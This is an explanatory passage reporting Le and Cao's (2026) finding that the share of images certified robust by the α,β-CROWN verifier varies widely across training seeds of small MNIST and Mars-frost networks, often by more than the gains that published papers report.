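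Verification results can also depend heavily on chance, as Le and Cao (2026) found in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They then tested each network on 100 images with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The verifier had up to five minutes per image to prove that changing each pixel value by at most 0.007 could not change the network's answer.

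The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images with a proof of robustness averaged 54.3%, but varied much more between networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second dataset, of frost on Mars, the standard deviation of this share reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare this variation with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none was reported with a confidence interval.

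Picking the best seed does not reliably solve the problem. When Le and Cao split the test images into two halves, the networks' results on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or more for MNIST, but at only 0.31 for one perturbation size on the Mars images. Their networks were small and trained in the ordinary way, so the spread may differ for networks built to be verifiable. Some of the spread may reflect how hard each network is to verify within five minutes, because an image that isn't proved robust in that time may still have no attack.
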